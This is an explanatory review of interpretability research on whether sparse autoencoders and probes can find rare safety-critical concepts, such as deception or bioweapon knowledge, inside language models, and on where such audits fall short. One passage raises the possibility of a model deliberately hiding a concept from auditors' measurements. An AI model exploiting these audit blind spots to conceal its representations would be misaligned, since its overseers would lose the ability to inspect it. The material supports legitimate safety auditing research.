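# Do Neural Networks Encode Rare, Safety-Critical Concepts Too Sparsely to Be Detected?

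## What it means for a network to encode a concept sparsely

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Part of the motive is safety. An audit is an organised search for hidden or dangerous properties of a trained model, and auditors would like to check directly whether the model represents concepts such as deception or the steps for making a weapon. But these concepts may come up so rarely that a tool trained on the network's ordinary activity would have almost no examples to learn from.

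In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied the inside of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, or once in several thousand novels, they expected a tool like theirs to need on the order of a billion working units before one of them stood for that concept alone. Their largest tool had about 12 million. Whether an audit would therefore miss the concept depends a good deal on what "sparsely encoded" means, and people use the phrase for several different things.

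### Directions, superposition and interference

For each token, every layer of the model produces an activation vector, which is a list of numbers, often thousands of them. One can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A concept is an idea that a person can name, such as "deception" or "the element hafnium". A feature is a pattern that the network encodes, whether or not anyone has found it.

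*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) set out an account of features that much later work builds on. In this account, each feature has a direction, which is a fixed vector in activation space. The activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions of all active features, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is active. To read a feature, one takes the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction, which measures how far the vector extends in that direction. The account is a hypothesis, though a fair amount of evidence supports it.

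If all feature directions had to be perpendicular, a layer with 4,000 dimensions could represent only 4,000 features, and language contains far more things worth representing. Networks get around this limit through superposition, storing more features than the layer has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is possible because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The overlap causes interference, a false signal in one feature's readout that comes from other active features with overlapping directions.

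A small case fits in a plane. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, and Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, both use it. Three features share two dimensions, with directions 120° apart:

w₁ = (1, 0)  w₂ = (−½, √3/2)  w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Any two of these directions have a dot product of −½. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0) and the three readouts are 1, −½ and −½. The two negative readouts are interference. A ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them and leaves the correct answer. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, the vector is (½, √3/2) and the readouts are ½, ½ and −1. After the ReLU, the right two features appear at half their true strength. If all three features are equally active, the directions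 cancel to (0, 0), which is also the vector when no features are active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

The scheme works as long as features are seldom active together. If each of the three is active on one token in a thousand, independently of the others, exactly two coincide on about three tokens in a million and all three on one in a billion. Elhage and colleagues saw this effect in small trained networks with five features and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition therefore causes little interference when all the features are rare, but a single rare feature among common ones is a harder case.

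### The sparse autoencoder

In the plane the directions are given. In a real network nobody knows them, and the usual way to estimate them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler model that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few active units out of a large set. Each unit is a latent, and the full set of latents with their directions is the dictionary. The SAE's encoder turns an activation vector x into a strength for every latent:

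fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The decoder adds the latents' directions dᵢ back together, weighted by those strengths:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts eᵢ, cᵢ, dᵢ and b to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is a sparsity penalty. λ sets how much extra error is acceptable for less activity. Nobody labels the tokens or specifies concepts in advance. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used a variant that directly controls the number of active latents by keeping only the k largest strengths on each token. They trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's activity over 40 billion tokens. A concept that occurs once per billion tokens would appear about 40 times in that much text.

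The training objective treats rare concepts differently from weak ones. Suppose a concept appears with strength a on a share p of tokens (its frequency), and its direction overlaps with no other. Without a latent, each occurrence adds a² to the loss. With a unit-length latent active at strength f, each occurrence adds (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. A latent therefore lowers the loss only if a is above λ/2, however rare or common the concept, and the average reduction is p(a − λ/2)², which shrinks in proportion to p. A strong but rare concept can still go without a latent because latents and training examples are limited and more common concepts offer larger reductions.

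Templeton and colleagues used λ = 5, which puts the cut-off at 2.5. They had rescaled the activation vectors so that a typical vector in a layer of 4,096 numbers, for example, would have length 64. A signal well below a tenth of that length can exceed the cut-off.

A latent is alive if it ever activates and dead otherwise, but researchers can only check a finite sample of tokens. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens. By that test, 2% of latents were dead in their dictionary of about 1 million, 35% in the one of 4 million and 65% in the one of 34 million. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens has only a 1% chance of appearing in such a sample, so they would almost certainly have counted even a perfect latent for it as dead.

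Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced much latent death to a mechanical cause, so the 65% should not be read as a collection of detectors for rare concepts. Some layers have a large constant offset in their activation vectors, which holds many latents below zero on every input from the start of training. A latent that never activates receives no training signal through its encoder, so it tends to stay dead. With identical settings, almost no latents died on the language model GPT-2, while 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Subtracting the average activation vector removed this kind of death, and Simon and colleagues could train a dictionary with no dead latents for every language model they tried.

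### Two senses of "sparse"

Neuroscientists use "sparse" in two senses. Lifetime sparseness is how rarely one unit responds across many inputs, and population sparseness is how few of many units respond to one input. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*, a neuroscience paper, applies one index to both. For units that are either on or off, the index reduces to (1 − s)/(1 − 1/n), where s is the share of the n entries (inputs for lifetime sparseness, units for population sparseness) that are on. It runs from 0 (everything on) to 1 (a single entry on). The table applies it to four imaginary units and five inputs.

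| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Lifetime sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Unit C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Unit D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Population sparseness | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | |

Suppose a concept is present only on input 5, and unit A responds only to that input. Unit A is then as sparse over its lifetime as a unit can be, but input 5 activates every unit, so the input's population sparseness is zero. Input 1 activates only unit D, but D responds to every input and so carries no information about which one is present. The two kinds of sparseness are still equal on average. Ten of the twenty cells are on, so the average unit responds to half the inputs and the average input activates half the units. The two differ only for particular units and inputs, which matters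 in an audit for one dangerous concept because it concerns a particular case.

The penalty in an SAE acts on population sparseness. On an average token, fewer than 300 latents were active in each of Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries. The largest had 12 million alive latents, so the average alive latent fired on fewer than one token in 40,000. Individual latents can differ greatly from that average. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines latents that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, which are not sparse over their lifetime even though they belong to a sparse dictionary. A latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would have to be at least 25,000 times rarer than one that fires on one token in 40,000.

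### Rare concepts need not be faint

A concept can also be faint, meaning that it produces only a small signal even when it is present. Faintness is different from rarity, though people often confuse the two. The clearest example of a rare concept with a strong signal comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which trained SAEs on a small one-layer language model. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens, about one in 770, but one latent responded to it strongly and specifically. Arabic accounted for 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, and for 98% of those on which its activity exceeded 5. Subtracting the latent's contribution made the model's predictions of Arabic text worse, so the signal affected the model's output. This shows that a rare concept can produce a strong signal, but the researchers chose the example partly because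 it was easy to analyse, and it doesn't show that the same is true of other rare concepts, or of concepts as rare as one in a billion tokens.

Toy networks let researchers study the effect of frequency more systematically, because they can set how often each feature occurs. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained networks on features whose frequencies fell off steeply, as word frequencies do, and measured the length of each feature's direction. In networks with little superposition, the lengths clustered near 0 or 1, so the network had either stored a feature more or less fully or ignored it. In networks with strong superposition, the most frequent features had lengths above 1, while the rarer ones had lengths slightly below 1 and overlapped more with their neighbours. This suggests that, under strong superposition, a rare feature is nearly as strong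 as a common one but gets more interference from other features.

Liu and colleagues produced strong superposition using a training rule that pushes every vector's length towards 1, so the result comes partly from the rule itself. They also found strong superposition in four families of real language models trained without this rule, but that evidence comes from the vectors for output tokens. Abstract concepts in the middle layers could behave differently.

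*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) also suggests that interference is the main problem for rare features. In a toy network trained on word statistics, a linear readout was adequate for the 522 most frequent words, but 4,073 others needed a non-linear step to filter out interference.

An SAE can make a concept look weaker than it is in the network. By the algebra above, it measures a feature of true strength a as a − λ/2. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives a further loss: the SAE shrinks features whose directions overlap heavily, sometimes to zero. Standard quality scores can miss such losses. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied models in which up to 99.9% of the variance in the activation vectors lies along one dominant direction. In these models, a dictionary can explain 99.96% of the total variance and still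 leave 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. A weak or absent latent is therefore poor evidence that the network's own signal is weak.

### Three questions in one

Asking whether networks encode safety-critical concepts too sparsely to detect combines three questions, and the answer to one does not settle the others.

Whether a concept is rare depends on the body of text and on how the concept is defined. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Stories about liars might be common in a corpus in which the model itself almost never lies.

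*Does the network encode the concept with few units, or weakly?* This question is about the network itself and covers population sparseness, signal strength and the interference around the signal.

Whether a detector misses a concept depends on the tool and on the sample of text that the auditor runs through the network. Shi and colleagues give an example in which the tool is entirely to blame. Two features share a single dimension, one in the positive direction and the other in the negative. When the features are rare, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, failing only when they coincide. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each, however rare they are, so an auditor with only the linear score would think that the network had half lost the concept.

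The dispute over sparse encoding concerns natural rarity, where the only obstacle to detection is that the concept is rare. A model that deliberately concealed a concept would pose a different problem, because it might keep the concept out of whatever auditors measure, and collecting more text might not help.

There are three views on that dispute. Chris Olah, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, worried in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that rare features may be missing from any dictionary that is practical to train. A more hopeful view is that auditors who can name a concept in advance don't need the whole dictionary, because they can train a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect one concept in activation vectors. And lsgos, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, doubted in *The 'strong' feature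 hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) that networks store one unit per concept. If they don't, a network may encode a concept even when no latent corresponds to it.

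## The view that rare concepts lie beyond the reach of dictionaries

Olah described the worry about missing features in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of July 2024, two months after *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared. The team asks readers to treat these informal updates like a colleague's thoughts at a lab meeting. Olah's note gives the reasoning behind this view, and most of the numbers come from an experiment in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

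### The dark matter argument

Olah began with San Francisco. The team's largest dictionary, which Olah put at 13 million features, had latents for some of the city's neighbourhoods but not for details such as small coffee shops and which streets cross, although Claude could answer questions about them. A neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks. If Claude has a feature for each, and if other topics are like San Francisco, the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, or more than a billion. The missing features would appear correspondingly less often in the text.

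Other hints pointed the same way. Claude could identify Chris Olah, but the team was a long way from extracting a latent for him. Olah also suspected that networks have features devoted to memorised text, which could be numerous and extremely sparse. Perhaps, then, most features are very rare, and without a breakthrough it may be "effectively impossible" to resolve those below some frequency. Olah called these features dark matter, in the older sense of matter that nobody can observe directly but whose effects are visible.

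In the same note, Olah compared dictionary learning to a telescope that first showed the brightest stars and now shows fainter ones. Rare features can still activate strongly when they occur, so the difficulty in finding them is more a shortage of data than of sensitivity.

Olah added that rare features may be "less important, since they're uncommon". That is reasonable if importance means how much a feature contributes to the model's average prediction. That average matters less to an auditor looking for weapons knowledge, because a single use of that knowledge could do serious harm. Olah also thought it possible, but very uncertain, that someone could make dictionary learning orders of magnitude more efficient.

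The weak step in the argument is inferring that the network has a separate feature for each thing it knows. If Claude can answer a question about a coffee shop, the information must be somewhere in the network, but the middle layer need not have a direction specific to that shop. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" would together identify New York City. If the network represents many concepts through such combinations, the hundredfold estimate is too high.

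Larger dictionaries seem to pick up concepts that smaller ones lack, which gives the argument some support. In the dictionary with 1 million latents, a single latent stood for San Francisco. The 4-million dictionary had two in its place, and the 34-million dictionary had eleven narrower ones, a pattern known as feature splitting. Splitting alone could mean only that a larger dictionary divides the same material more finely. But the two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents for earthquakes, and Templeton and colleagues found nothing related among the nearest latents of the smallest one.

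Indirect evidence also suggests that dictionaries leave out something the model uses. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activation vectors with their 16-million-latent dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* concluded that a full map of a leading model's concepts might take "billions or trillions of features". But rare features may not account for the whole gap. Gao and colleagues fit their error measurements much better when they assumed that some error would remain no matter how many latents they added. They suggested that this remaining error might come from noise or from another kind of structure.

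### The completeness experiment

To test which concepts had latents, Templeton and colleagues first confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. They then searched the 34-million-latent dictionary and found latents for about 60% of the boroughs.

The researchers looked for a concept by giving the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and taking the five latents most active on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent from the texts that activated it. A human rater then judged whether any explanation singled out the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing the latent responded to. "Mentions of mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not have counted as a match, but it would just barely have counted with "especially" in place of "such as".

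For a more detailed study, they took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single-word names that have few other meanings and vary widely in frequency. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name, with a space on either side, in text similar to the dictionaries' training data.

Common elements almost always had latents and rare ones usually did not, and the other categories followed the same pattern. In each dictionary, the chance that a concept had a latent passed 50% slightly below a reference frequency of one divided by the number of alive latents. The table gives this reference frequency, calculated from the published dictionary sizes and shares of dead latents.

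| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Alive | One over the number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

When Templeton and colleagues multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided. At the threshold, a concept has even odds of having a latent. Because the shared curve is a gradual S-shape, some concepts below the threshold have latents and some above it have none.

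The agreement across four categories and three dictionaries makes this good evidence for concepts of the kind tested. Deception is different because no single word marks it. A text can be deceptive without mentioning deceit, so nobody can measure how common deception is by searching for a name. Even when a concept has a name, its feature may be active more often than the name appears, since many of the latents for countries also fired where a text described the country without naming it. Broad dangerous topics may also be fairly common in text, since the largest dictionary had a latent for producing biological weapons. The rule is more discouraging for the specific details within such a topic.

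The matching procedure could err in both directions. It would miss a latent that ranked sixth in strength or responded earlier in the phrase, but raters also accepted latents that covered only part of a concept.

A more serious gap is that Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether dictionaries miss an element because it was rare in the model's training data or because it was rare in the dictionaries' own. They trained the dictionaries on a mixture of text very similar to Claude's training data, so elements that were rare in one were also rare in the other. If rarity in Claude's data is the cause, Claude may never have formed a clear feature for the rarest elements, and no dictionary could find one. But if the cause is the dictionary's data, auditors could help by training the dictionary on text with more examples of those elements.

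A case from computer vision suggests that the dictionary's training data can matter. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes dictionaries trained on image models' responses to a collection of bird photographs. Very few of the birds have purple underparts, and none of the four images the researchers retrieved for that concept showed it. They attribute the failure to the dictionary having too few examples to learn from. The image models had learned from far larger collections, so the shortage was mainly in the dictionary's own data. But this is one example, and the researchers did not test their explanation by adding more birds with purple underparts.

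### The link to Zipf's law

Templeton and colleagues speculated that their rule might be connected to Zipf's law, a pattern common in word counts and many other collections. Under the law, the nth most common item occurs about 1/n as often as the most common one, so the millionth most common concept would occur about a tenth as often as the hundred-thousandth.

Suppose a dictionary with N latents covers exactly the N most common concepts, and the nth most common concept has frequency C/n, where C is a constant. The rarest concept covered then has frequency C/N, so a dictionary ten times larger reaches concepts ten times rarer. This explains why the threshold is inversely proportional to the number of latents, but not why C is just under 1, which is a separate finding.

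A dictionary would tend to cover the most common concepts first because the benefit of a latent is proportional to its concept's frequency, as the earlier algebra showed. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out what follows in a simplified model, where every feature is either absent or present with strength 1, all feature directions are perpendicular, and each latent serves one feature. The best use of N latents is then to give them to the N most frequent features. If the frequency pᵢ of the ith most common feature also falls as a power of rank,

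pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)

then the remaining loss that more latents could remove falls as N^−α. Real dictionaries show a power law of this sort.

But real features differ in strength, which changes the order. By the earlier formula, p(a − λ/2)², with λ = 5, a feature of strength 10 is worth as much as a feature of strength 5 that is nine times as common. These differences in strength may be one reason the measured curve slopes gradually instead of dropping at the threshold.

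The extrapolation to very rare concepts also depends on how quickly concept frequencies keep falling. The three dictionaries differ by a factor of about 11 in alive latents, and a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens is more than 80 times rarer than the limit of the largest. If the frequency of the nth most common concept fell in proportion to n^−1.5 beyond that limit, as in a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, about 230 million alive latents would be enough to reach it. But even a billion could be too few if a few common features with several dimensions absorbed many latents, which they also consider possible.

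### The cost of a billion latents

The billion alive latents that the inverse rule demands for a once-in-a-billion concept would each have an encoder vector and a decoder vector as long as the layer's activation vector. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the number of parameters is

2 × 4,096 × 10⁹ ≈ 8 × 10¹²

This is about 8 trillion for one layer. Anthropic has not published the width of Claude 3 Sonnet. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains guesses of about 8,200 and 12,000, which would double or triple the total. If 65% of the latents died, as in Anthropic's largest dictionary, the builders would have to start with almost 3 billion latents.

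The dictionary also needs examples. Templeton and colleagues reasoned that if a latent must see its concept some fixed number of times, the amount of training text has to grow in proportion to the number of latents. Nobody knows the right number of sightings, but suppose it is 1,000. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, this takes

1,000 × 10⁹ = 10¹² tokens

or a trillion. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, a post by an interpretability company, reports that its engineers collected 3 billion activation vectors overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a language model with a trillion parameters. At that rate, a trillion would take about 330 nights.

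Each figure is feasible by itself. A trillion vectors of 4,096 two-byte numbers take up about 8 petabytes. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total to produce Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of dictionaries and similar tools for its Gemma 3 language models.

Computation is the harder problem, because an ordinary SAE compares every token with every latent. With a billion latents, the encoder alone needs about 8 trillion arithmetic operations per token. Total computation grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. Going from 12 million alive latents to a billion therefore takes about 83 times as much computation per token, and about 7,000 times as much in total if the training text has to grow in proportion to the latents.

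Gao and colleagues found a milder trend. On GPT-4, a dictionary with n latents needed a number of training tokens that grew only as about n^0.65 before its error settled. On that trend, 83 times as many latents would need only about 18 times as much text and about 1,500 times as much computation. But they expected the trend to break down, since each latent would learn from fewer tokens as the dictionary grew. That would presumably hurt coverage of rare concepts first. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, so the largest models, which auditors most want to check, take the most computation to cover.

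All these figures are for one layer. Templeton and colleagues thought that extracting every feature from every layer with their methods would take much more compute than training the language model, and they called this untenable. A dictionary that spans several layers at once does not easily solve this problem. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the technical paper on Google's collection, explains that memory and compute rise with the number of layers included.

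### Dictionaries since 2024

Large public projects have since put much of their effort into covering more layers and models. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists dictionaries for every layer of ten versions of Gemma 3, in widths of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents. The wider ones are less than a hundredth the size of Anthropic's largest dictionary of 2024. If the inverse rule holds for Gemma, a dictionary of that width should have a 50% chance of including a concept that occurs about once in 262,000 tokens. The team also wrote that it had lowered the priority of fundamental research on tools like SAEs.

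Better training has reduced the share of latents that die. Gao and colleagues initialized each latent's encoder vector parallel to its decoder vector and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the others. Only 7% of their 16 million latents died, leaving about 15 million alive, more than Templeton and colleagues got from a dictionary twice as large. Having fewer dead latents makes a dictionary of a given size more useful, but under the rule, even a dictionary with none would need about a billion latents.

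Templeton and colleagues suggested a mixture of experts as one way to reduce computation. This divides the latents into groups and sends each token to only a few groups, so the computation per token grows more slowly than the dictionary. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) pursues this approach. Mixtures of experts reduce the computation per token but do not supply more examples of a rare concept.

Another idea was to learn more from each example. In April 2024, Anthropic proposed changing the SAE's training objective to include information about how each latent affects the language model's output. In a brief trial on a one-layer model, the resulting latents looked about as good as ordinary ones, though the researchers did not consider the trial conclusive.

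The largest reported saving in data comes from Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. Their method, BeFOND, corrects for the fact that latents for rare features learn slowly. To see why they do, take a latent with direction d that is fully active exactly when its concept is present. The concept appears on a share p of tokens, and on those tokens the average activation vector, leaving other features aside, is μ. Ordinary gradient descent with step size η changes d, on average per token, by

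η p (μ − d)

A latent for a concept that occurs once in a million tokens therefore learns a thousand times more slowly than one for a concept that occurs once in a thousand. BeFOND divides the change by π, a running estimate of how often the latent is active:

η (p/π)(μ − d)

Once π is close to p, the two cancel, and rare and common latents learn at the same rate. In practice the gap in learning rates was already smaller, because Adam, the optimiser Anthropic used for its dictionaries, offsets some of it.

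Vafaii and colleagues trained a BeFOND dictionary with about 524,000 latents on the language model Gemma 2 2B. In sparse probing, which tests how well individual latents detect concepts from a benchmark, it matched the original Gemma Scope dictionaries after about 6 million tokens. Google had trained those on 8 billion. The BeFOND dictionary's quality also kept improving as they widened it from 16,000 latents, while the methods they compared it with mostly levelled off. This is the best sign so far that widening dictionaries can keep improving them.

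The thousandfold reduction in tokens is less dramatic than it looks. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary dictionaries on between 5 million and 500 million tokens and found that sparse-probing scores barely changed. A benchmark needs many labelled examples of each concept, so its concepts are unlikely to be very rare. Using fewer tokens also need not reduce computation by the same factor, because BeFOND finds the active latents through repeated updates, while an ordinary SAE uses a single pass.

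Individual latents do need more data. Ghosh and colleagues checked how many latents in a smaller run closely matched one in the 500-million-token run. For one type of dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, the share was 2% at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. Some of the mismatch isn't due to the amount of data, since two dictionaries trained on the same text from different random starting points also learn substantially different latents. Still, a dictionary can score well on common tests long before its individual latents have settled, and an auditor looking for one rare concept depends on a particular latent.

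Rescaling the updates also can't create examples. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens has about a 0.6% chance of appearing in a sample of 6 million. If BeFOND's thousandfold saving reduced the trillion tokens estimated above to a billion, the concept would appear about once on average, with a 37% chance of never appearing.

Choosing different training text can help where faster learning cannot. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, distinguishes a lack of examples from errors in encoding, and reports that specialised sampling improves access to rare concepts. Ghosh and colleagues tried automatically picking activation vectors far from those already chosen. This often produced latents that were easier to describe, but it made reconstruction worse. Easier descriptions also don't show that rare concepts gained latents. A more direct method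 is to train on text in which the rare concept is common, but someone has to know beforehand which concept to look for.

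## The view that safety-critical concepts can be found by looking for them

Auditors often know which concepts to look for. They can decide that deception or pathogen design is worth checking without a complete map of the model, and they can then choose text that contains the concept. By the estimate above, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear 1,000 times in about a trillion tokens of ordinary text. A person or another language model could write 1,000 short passages about it in perhaps 100,000 tokens.

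The benefit of giving a concept a latent is proportional to the concept's frequency in the training text. If auditors choose text in which the concept occurs once in a thousand tokens instead of once in a billion, the benefit rises a millionfold, as long as the network responds to that text as strongly as it would to natural examples. On this view, the rule that ties coverage to dictionary size applies to ordinary text, which auditors don't have to use. They do need a network that encodes the concept and examples that activate it.

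### Dictionaries trained on chosen text

In its *Circuits Updates* of September 2024, Anthropic reported that even its dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet had few latents specific to biological weapons. The most relevant ones responded to resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. To find more specific ones, Anthropic generated synthetic text about bioweapons and added it to the dictionary's training mix. Afterwards, the most important latent for predicting whether a biology prompt was harmful responded to passages about modifying pathogens, for example so that they "survive and remain infectious". Another important latent responded to the dispersal of viral particles.

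The experiment with chemical elements left open whether latents are missing because Claude was trained on too little text about a concept or because the dictionary was. Here the researchers changed only the dictionary's training data, so that data accounted for at least part of the shortage. But the new latents don't necessarily match single features in Claude. A dictionary trained on a lot of text about modifying viruses would benefit from a latent for that combination, even if Claude represents it as several general features that are active together. The difference may not matter much to an auditor who only wants to be alerted when the concept appears.

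Anthropic did not report how many bioweapons concepts the researchers looked for, or how many of them had latents before and after the change. The result shows that oversampling a topic can add specific latents, but not how many are still missing.

Writing synthetic text requires the auditor to describe the topic fairly well. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) instead started from a few real examples and searched existing text for more. They call a sparse autoencoder trained on the retrieved text a specialised sparse autoencoder. For physics, they used about 9,200 tokens from papers as seed data and searched a large collection of web pages for similar material. Their preferred search method was dense retrieval, which uses a separate model to turn each document into a vector. They kept the documents whose vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as those of the seed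 data. This worked better than keyword search, especially when they tested the autoencoders on physics text in a different format.

Muhamed and colleagues used the 13.9 million tokens from the search to continue training an existing dictionary of about 16,000 latents for the language model Gemma 2B. They counted a word as covered if it was among the ten tokens that some latent promoted most strongly in the model's predictions. By this indirect measure, the specialised dictionary covered more of the rare words in physics papers than a dictionary that had continued training on general web text.

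Some concepts are rare even within physics, and ordinary training still favours the common ones, because it minimises the average loss over a batch of N examples. Muhamed and colleagues also tried minimising a tilted loss:

(1/t) log[(1/N) Σᵢ exp(t Lᵢ)]

Here Lᵢ is the SAE's usual loss on example i, and t is the tilt. The formula approaches the ordinary average loss as t approaches zero, and the largest loss in the batch as t grows. In between, each example influences training in proportion to exp(t Lᵢ), so examples with higher losses count for more.

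Suppose a batch has 999 tokens with a loss of 1, and one token with a rare concept and a loss of 5. In ordinary training, the rare token has 0.1% of the influence. With t = 1 it has about 5%, and with t = 2 it has about 75%.

Tilting helps rare concepts because a concept without a latent tends to have a high loss. But it also favours anything else that is hard to reconstruct, including noise, and it doesn't help with a concept that is absent from the batch. In the physics experiment, dictionaries trained with more tilt had a larger share of their coverage on rare words. Their latents also tended to be broader, which Muhamed and colleagues consider better for detecting a concept than for controlling it precisely.

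The paper's best-known result, a gain of 12.5 percentage points, comes from a test that used ordinary training. Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using the Bias in Bios collection of professional biographies. In the training examples, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier relied heavily on gender. The researchers then removed the latents most responsible for that reliance and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 76.0% with a general dictionary and 88.5% with a specialised one, trained on 8 million tokens retrieved using only five biographies. When they retrained the classifier after removing the latents, the gap nearly disappeared, with accuracies of 89.0% and 89.5%.

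Gender is a common concept, so this result is weak evidence about rare ones. In a more relevant variation, the researchers cut the general dictionary to an eighth of its width so that it would lack many useful latents. Worst-group accuracy fell to 48.6%, and specialised training of the smaller dictionary raised it to 78.8%. This time the specialised dictionary kept its advantage after the classifier was retrained, at 88.5% against 57.1%. Well-chosen training text can apparently make up for much of what a small dictionary lacks.

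Researchers have since trained dictionaries on other narrow collections. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes dictionaries for news headlines, speeches in the US Congress and the internal activity of protein models. The Congressional dictionary has latents for postal reform and for North Dakota and its communities, which presumably come up much more often in Congress than in general text. However, the headline and speech dictionaries take one vector for each text as input, so they describe a body of writing better than they describe a language model's processing of each token.

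### Probes without a dictionary

An auditor who is looking for one concept can skip the dictionary and train a probe. The simplest kind estimates the probability that the concept is present in an activation vector x:

P(present) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Training adjusts the vector w and the number b so that this probability is high on examples labelled as containing the concept and low on the others. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a probe has 4,097 numbers to learn, compared with about 8 trillion for a dictionary with a billion latents. All of the probe's capacity goes to this one concept. The auditor also decides what share of the training examples contain the concept, so the concept's natural frequency does not affect training.

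Probes also add little computation, because the language model has already computed x. Anthropic tested both probes and partly retrained models, trained on synthetic data, as detectors of harmful content. The best of these methods added about one layer's worth of computation and slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25% to the model's computation.

A dictionary might still help when labelled examples are scarce, since a good latent has already isolated its concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. It compared ordinary probes on the activation vectors of Gemma 2 9B with probes that used only the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. One experiment varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, and another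 varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.

They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data. Adding the latent-based probes to the available methods did not meaningfully raise the average AUC at any setting.

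This is good evidence that an auditor with a few labelled examples loses little by ignoring the dictionary. It's weaker evidence about extremely rare behaviours, because even in the 5% setting, positive examples are 5,000 times as common as a behaviour found in one reply in 100,000.

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, reported slightly better results for dictionaries trained with extra biology text, on the single task of separating harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. On synthetic prompts, probes on latents roughly matched or slightly outperformed probes on activation vectors. On a test set labelled "human", probes on activation vectors did slightly better for Claude 3 Sonnet. The extra biology text helped on every test set except this one. Latents learned from synthetic text may therefore be less useful on the prompts that real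 users write.

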